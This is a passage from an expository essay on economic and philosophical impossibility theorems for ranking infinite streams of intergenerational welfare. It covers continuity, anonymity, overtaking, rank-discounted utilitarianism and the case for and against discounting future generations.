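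We can use Basu and Mitra's intervals to see how numerical representation can have this effect, even without stationarity. We make two copies of x(p), giving the first t generations 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. If the function is monotone and anonymous, the swapping argument still shows that the intervals between the two copies' values don't overlap for different p. Without strong Pareto, however, an interval may have zero length. The intervals of positive length each contain a different rational number, so we can list them. That leaves infinitely many values of p for which the two copies have the same value.

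For those values, the two copies are equally good. Monotonicity places every other head of length t between them, so no such head makes any difference. Each t adds its own list of exceptions, but the combined exceptions still fit in a single list. Some x(p) therefore remains on which no head of any length matters. So a monotone, anonymous social welfare function can never be sensitive to the present, whether or not it is continuous. For example, with two welfare levels, Dubey and Laguzzi's function does not depend on what the early generations receive once infinitely many later ones have 0.

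Streams like x(p) are unusual, but stationarity can also create conflicts between conditions on much simpler streams. In *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) consider a condition they call restricted dominance, which requires that lowering only the first generation's welfare always makes a constant stream worse. For example, (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, ...) must be worse than (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, ...). With welfare levels from 0 to 1, they prove that no monotone social welfare function satisfies restricted dominance, anonymity, stationarity and a very weak form of continuity together. The other conditions are compatible without stationarity. Their explanation is that if the present generation's welfare counts, and the same rule applies again from each later date, the rule is less sensitive to the welfare of the generations that follow.

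The table lists what each result assumes in addition to anonymity. Welfare can take any value from 0 to 1 unless the table notes otherwise.

| Result | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Strong Pareto, sup-norm continuity | No complete and transitive ranking exists |
| Fleurbaey and Michel | Weak Pareto, sup-norm continuity | No ranking exists |
| Sakai | Sensitivity to the present, sup-norm continuity | No ranking exists, even an incomplete or intransitive one |
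| Basu and Mitra, Theorem 1 | Strong Pareto | No social welfare function exists, even with only two welfare levels |
| Basu and Mitra, Theorem 2 | Gains count when one generation or every generation benefits | No social welfare function exists |
| Svensson | Strong Pareto | A complete and transitive ranking exists |
| Dubey and Laguzzi | Almost weak Pareto | A social welfare function exists exactly when no subset of the possible levels is ordered like the integers |
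| Mitra | Monotonicity, stationarity | A ranking with a social welfare function is insensitive to the present |

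## Which requirement can be given up, and does the theorem support discounting?

Anyone who wants a ranking of infinite futures must drop or weaken at least one of Sakai's three properties. Continuity is the natural one to consider first, because the proof depends on measuring the distance between two streams by the largest change for any one generation.

### Other measures of distance

In the grid argument, the first generation gains 1 while n later generations lose 1/n each. Svensson used a distance that adds up the differences between two streams, with a cap of 1. Under this distance, the rearranged streams stay at distance 1 from the stream they approach in sup distance, however fine the grid. The proof fails because continuity applies only if they converge to that stream.

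A simple ranking then has all three properties. It ranks x at least as high as y when the total losses from moving from y to x are finite and the total gains are at least as large. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, call this the sum preorder. It is anonymous, because a finite rearrangement leaves the total unchanged, and it satisfies strong Pareto, so it is sensitive to the present. It is also continuous in the summed distance, because moving a stream by a summed distance of 0.01 changes its total advantage over any other stream by at most 0.01. The ranking is incomplete because it can't compare streams such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), where moving from one to the other brings infinite gains and infinite losses. Svensson showed that a complete ranking can also combine anonymity, strong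 Pareto and this kind of continuity.

The conflict returns if we raise each difference to a power p greater than 1 before adding and take the p-th root of the total. With p = 2, a hundred losses of 0.01 give a distance of 0.1, and ten thousand losses of 0.0001 give a distance of 0.01. The distance shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, so the proof works again. Estevan and colleagues report a general test that Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra proved for a family of common distances. An anonymous ranking with strong Pareto can be continuous only if the streams whose welfare adds up to 1 are all at least some fixed positive distance from the all-zero stream. The sup distance fails this test because one unit spread evenly over n generations is only 1/n away from zero.

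The summed distance also has a drawback. If every generation loses 0.001, the new stream is at the maximum distance of 1 from the original, as far away as if every generation had lost everything. Continuity then does not protect against small errors that affect all generations, although protection against small errors was the main reason for wanting it.

Comparing streams one date at a time has the opposite effect. More sequences converge, so continuity is a stronger requirement. Consider (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...). By anonymity, the stream remains equally good however far we move the two 1s into the future. As we move them later, welfare at any given date eventually becomes 0, so the streams approach the all-zero stream. By continuity, the original stream is as good as the all-zero stream. The same holds for any finite block of welfare levels followed by zeros. Every stream is the date-by-date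 limit of such blocks as they get longer, so every stream is as good as the all-zero stream. If the ranking is also transitive, all streams are equally good.

Estevan and colleagues propose deriving the notion of closeness from the ranking itself. A ranking is continuous when, for each stream y, the set of streams at least as good as y and the set of streams at most as good as y are both closed, meaning that each contains all its limits. A topology specifies which sets are closed. Estevan and colleagues take the smallest topology that makes all these sets closed, and show that the ranking is continuous in exactly the topologies that include this one.

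This helps us find out which small changes a given ranking respects. But it does little to avoid Sakai's theorem, because every ranking is continuous in the topology derived from it, including one that places universal misery above near-universal perfection. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, similarly calls continuity in general "manipulable" because a suitable choice of distance makes any ranking continuous. A continuity axiom needs a notion of closeness that we can defend before we know which ranking we want.

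### Overtaking and the missing comparisons

Economists who give up sup-norm continuity often use an overtaking ranking, which compares running totals. In the simplest version, x is at least as good as y if, from some date onwards, the total welfare so far in x never falls below the total so far in y. Lauwers's example compares

(0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) with (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...).

The first stream's running total is always ahead, by 0.2 or 0.1, so the first stream is better. The sum preorder can't compare the two streams because both gains and losses are infinite.

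The extra comparisons depend on the order of the generations. Overtaking ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), although the second just swaps each generation with a neighbour. This doesn't violate finite anonymity, but it still looks like a preference for having good things earlier.

Overtaking is also incomplete. It cannot rank (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...), because the first stream's lead in the running totals goes 1, 0, −1, 0 and repeats forever. One way to complete the ranking is to choose which sets of dates are decisive, and count x as at least as good as y if x's running total is level or ahead at every date in a decisive set. For this to work, exactly one of each set and its complement must be decisive, the overlap of any two decisive sets must be decisive, and no finite set can be decisive. The Axiom of Choice, a standard assumption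 of set theory, implies that such a selection exists, but nobody can write one down.

Other methods of completing the ranking don't avoid this problem. Lauwers and William Zame independently proved that a complete and transitive ranking can't have an explicit description if it is anonymous and counts a change as an improvement whenever infinitely many generations gain and none lose. In Lauwers's version, this is true even if 0 and 1 are the only welfare levels. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof is almost no help in ranking actual streams. Giving up continuity while keeping anonymity and strong Pareto therefore means giving up completeness too, at least for a ranking that anyone could use.

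### Counting only the worst off

If we keep anonymity and continuity, we have to accept that the welfare of early generations sometimes makes no difference. Maximin is the most extreme of the familiar rules in this respect, since it depends only on the lowest welfare level. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, introduced by Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim, also takes higher levels into account. It sorts generations from worst off to best off and gives each rank a smaller weight than the one before.

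Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, each half the previous one, and every generation after the first has 0.5. If the first generation has 0.2, it comes first in the sorted list and contributes 0.2. The remaining weights add up to 1, so everyone else contributes 0.5 and the score is 0.7. Raising the first generation to 0.4 raises the score to 0.9. But raising it from 0.5 to 1 leaves the score at 1, because infinitely many generations are then worse off than the first, which leaves no weight for it.

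The rule also responds to gains that maximin ignores. If the first two generations have 0.1 and 0.3 and all others 0.5, raising the second to 0.4 lifts the score from 0.5 to 0.55, while the minimum stays at 0.1.

The dividing line is the limit inferior, the lowest level that infinitely many generations are at or arbitrarily close to, which is 0.5 in the example. Asheim and colleagues asked whether any ranking with strong anonymity, which allows every rearrangement, could respond to gains above this line. If such a ranking is also transitive, monotone and continuous in the sup distance, a gain to one generation makes no difference when it starts and ends between the limit inferior and the limit superior, the corresponding highest level.

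A mild equity axiom extends this result. It requires that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person never make things worse if the richer person's loss is small enough relative to the poorer person's gain. With this axiom added, a gain to a single generation cannot count if that generation starts at or above the limit inferior. Rank-discounted utilitarianism satisfies all these axioms and counts every gain that starts below the limit inferior, so it is as sensitive to single gains as the axioms allow. Without the equity axiom, a mirror-image rule that counts only gains above the limit superior is also possible.

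Under the paper's fifth axiom, adding one person at a given welfare level is acceptable exactly when adding infinitely many people at that level is acceptable. With this axiom, improving infinitely many lives can fail to make a stream better. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), although every second generation has the best life instead of the worst. Asheim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to accept, but argue that their rankings still give sensible advice on climate policy, which is to avoid future lives with low well-being.

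These rules can't satisfy sensitivity to the present, as Sakai's tail T shows. Welfare in T returns to 0 infinitely often, so its limit inferior is 0, the lowest possible level. No generation can be below that, so a gain to an early generation can't affect the ranking. On a path where welfare keeps rising, every generation is below the limit inferior, so they all affect the ranking. The earliest generations are the worst off and get the largest weights, so the ranking coincides with ordinary discounting. If climate damage made later generations poorer than earlier ones, the later ones would get the larger weights.

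### Discounted sums and the long run

A discounted sum is continuous but not anonymous. It is also sensitive to the present, because the first generation has a positive weight, so (1 | T) is better than (0 | T) for every tail T.

The effect on later generations depends heavily on the discount rate. Lauwers cites the example of a one-dollar investment that pays out in 200 years. To be better than consuming the dollar now, it must return about 16 dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

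Lowering the discount rate does not remove the problem. In another of Lauwers's examples, a society can cut its forest at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation 0.25. Or it can let the forest grow for n generations, which get 0.1 each, and then cut it at full capacity for the next n, which get 1 each. Every later generation gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation and weights scaled to add up to 1, waiting 79 generations before destroying the forest scores about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the sustainable policy. A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones the best time to destroy the forest.

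Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, proposes a compromise. Her criterion adds a term that depends only on the long run to a discounted sum, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking. One simple version averages the discounted sum and the limit inferior. The forest then scores 0.25 under the sustainable policy and about 0.15 under the destructive one. (Chichilnisky's general theorem allows long-run terms that nobody can describe explicitly; Lauwers suggests the limit inferior as a substitute.)

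This rule is continuous and sensitive to the present, but it violates anonymity because the discounted part makes (1, 0 | T) better than (0, 1 | T). It keeps the distant future from being ignored, which is a weaker aim than treating every generation equally.

### From impossibility to discounting

Some economists have treated the conflict as an argument for discounting. Tjalling Koopmans, who gave the first axiomatic derivation of the discounted sum in 1960, said he had an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally, but he defended discounting because neutrality conflicted with other axioms he found reasonable. In his Nobel lecture he described the resulting neglect of distant generations as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

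In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) called Koopmans's work a "crushing answer" to those who reject discounting. As Arrow presents it, a ranking of endless consumption streams that is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto must display impatience. He tentatively concluded that we should discount future welfare by about 1 per cent a year.

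Sakai's theorem strengthens the first step, because rejecting strong Pareto is no longer enough to escape the conflict. But the step from there to discounting is weak, because the theorem shows that three properties are incompatible, not which to reject. Continuity is a value judgement too, as Svensson remarked, so it has no automatic priority over fairness.

Even if we reject anonymity, the theorem does not imply that we should favour the present. Suppose we add up welfare using weights that have a finite total, rise for the first million generations and then shrink. This ranking is continuous and sensitive to the present, but it gives the millionth generation more weight than the first. Positive weights with a finite total must eventually become small, but they need not fall at a fixed annual rate starting now.

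Arrow also gave an argument that does not depend on an impossibility theorem. Suppose the first generation can give up some consumption to provide a small benefit to every later generation for ever. If we add up welfare without discounting, a finite loss produces an infinite gain, so almost any sacrifice is worth making. Arrow found the same difficulty in Ramsey's less artificial model, in which every generation can invest. Under the estimates Arrow used for how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, the optimal policy was to save at least two-thirds of income.

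This seems a better reason to doubt undiscounted addition than to doubt equal treatment. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5. Under the rank-discounted rule above, lowering the first generation by 0.1 to raise all later ones by 0.01 reduces the score from 1 to 0.91. The rule ranks the sacrifice as worse, even though it gives no generation extra weight because of its date. Arrow did not reject equal treatment entirely. He ends the lecture by suggesting that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while treating all later generations equally.

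Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, reply that the impossibility concerns rankings of all possible infinite streams, and that Ramsey had already found optimal savings plans without discounting in a narrower set of cases. They also justify declining weights on different grounds, because later generations may never exist. They imagine an impartial judge who might turn out to be any possible person, with an equal chance of being each, given that the person's generation comes to exist. The judge then weights each generation's total welfare by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist.

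If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, welfare a century from now would have a weight of about 0.90, and welfare a thousand years from now about 0.37. Arrow's 1 per cent gives a weight of about 0.37 after only a century. The probability weights still violate anonymity if we apply them to streams whose generations are all certain to exist. But they do not favour earlier people as such, since two people who are equally likely to exist count equally whenever they live.

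The method works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If the risk of extinction fell so fast that humanity had some chance of surviving for ever, that number would be infinite and the original problem would return. When the number is finite, the reply justifies a discount rate based on estimates of extinction risk. It does not justify choosing a rate just because treating generations equally is mathematically difficult.

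### Is infinity to blame?

One could object that the whole conflict is an artefact of assuming an endless future. A finite example helps to test this. Take 101 generations with the welfare levels

(0 | 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, 1).

The rearrangement from the grid argument turns these into

(1 | 0, 0.01, ..., 0.98, 0.99).

By anonymity, the two streams are equally good, although the first generation has gained 1 and a hundred others have lost 0.01 each. A rule that treats a loss of 0.01 for each of the hundred as tiny must therefore treat the first generation's gain from 0 to 1 as tiny too.

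The gain and the combined losses each change total welfare by 1, which is not tiny, and average welfare by about 0.0099. With ten thousand later generations and steps of 0.0001, the total still changes by 1, but the average changes by only about 0.0001. Small changes for everyone have only a small effect on the average because each life counts for less as the number of generations grows. The total gives each life full weight however many there are, so small changes for everyone can add up to any amount.

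So the objection is partly right. With any fixed, finite number of generations, total welfare is anonymous, continuous and always sensitive to the first generation, so there is no impossibility and Sakai's theorem gives no reason to discount. But there is still a choice between stability under small changes for everyone and full weight for each generation. Choosing stability leaves each generation with almost no weight when there are many generations, and with none when there are infinitely many.

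### Infinite ethics

Philosophers working on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many people, mostly use impossibility results to decide which requirements to drop. Goodman and Lederman give up completeness. They require strong Pareto and permutation invariance, the condition that rearranging the people in two outcomes in the same way doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

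Their argument, which they credit to Amanda Askell, starts with two separate infinite groups, A and B. In one outcome, everyone in A has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In the other, everyone in B has 1 and everyone else has 0. Exchanging the groups turns each outcome into the other, so neither can be better. If they were equally good, lowering one member of A to 0 would make the first outcome worse than the second. But A would still have infinitely many members with welfare 1, so a rearrangement could again exchange the two outcomes, and neither could be better. The outcomes must therefore be incomparable.

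Goodman and Lederman show that, for outcomes with finitely many welfare levels and given one further axiom about mixing outcomes, the sum preorder makes every comparison that any acceptable ranking makes. It does not satisfy sup-norm continuity. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the first person drops to 0. The sum preorder ranks this change as an improvement if everyone else gains the same positive amount, however small, but as a change for the worse if they gain nothing.

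Sakai's theorem is not prominent in this literature. Goodman and Lederman's introduction discusses the results of Basu and Mitra, Svensson, Lauwers and Zame, but does not mention Sakai. Among economists, Estevan and colleagues discuss the theorem by name, but Lauwers's survey cites only a later paper by Sakai. The IDEAS database lists two other papers by Sakai among the references of Banerjee and Mitra's *On the Continuity of Ethical Social Welfare Orders*, but not the one containing this theorem.
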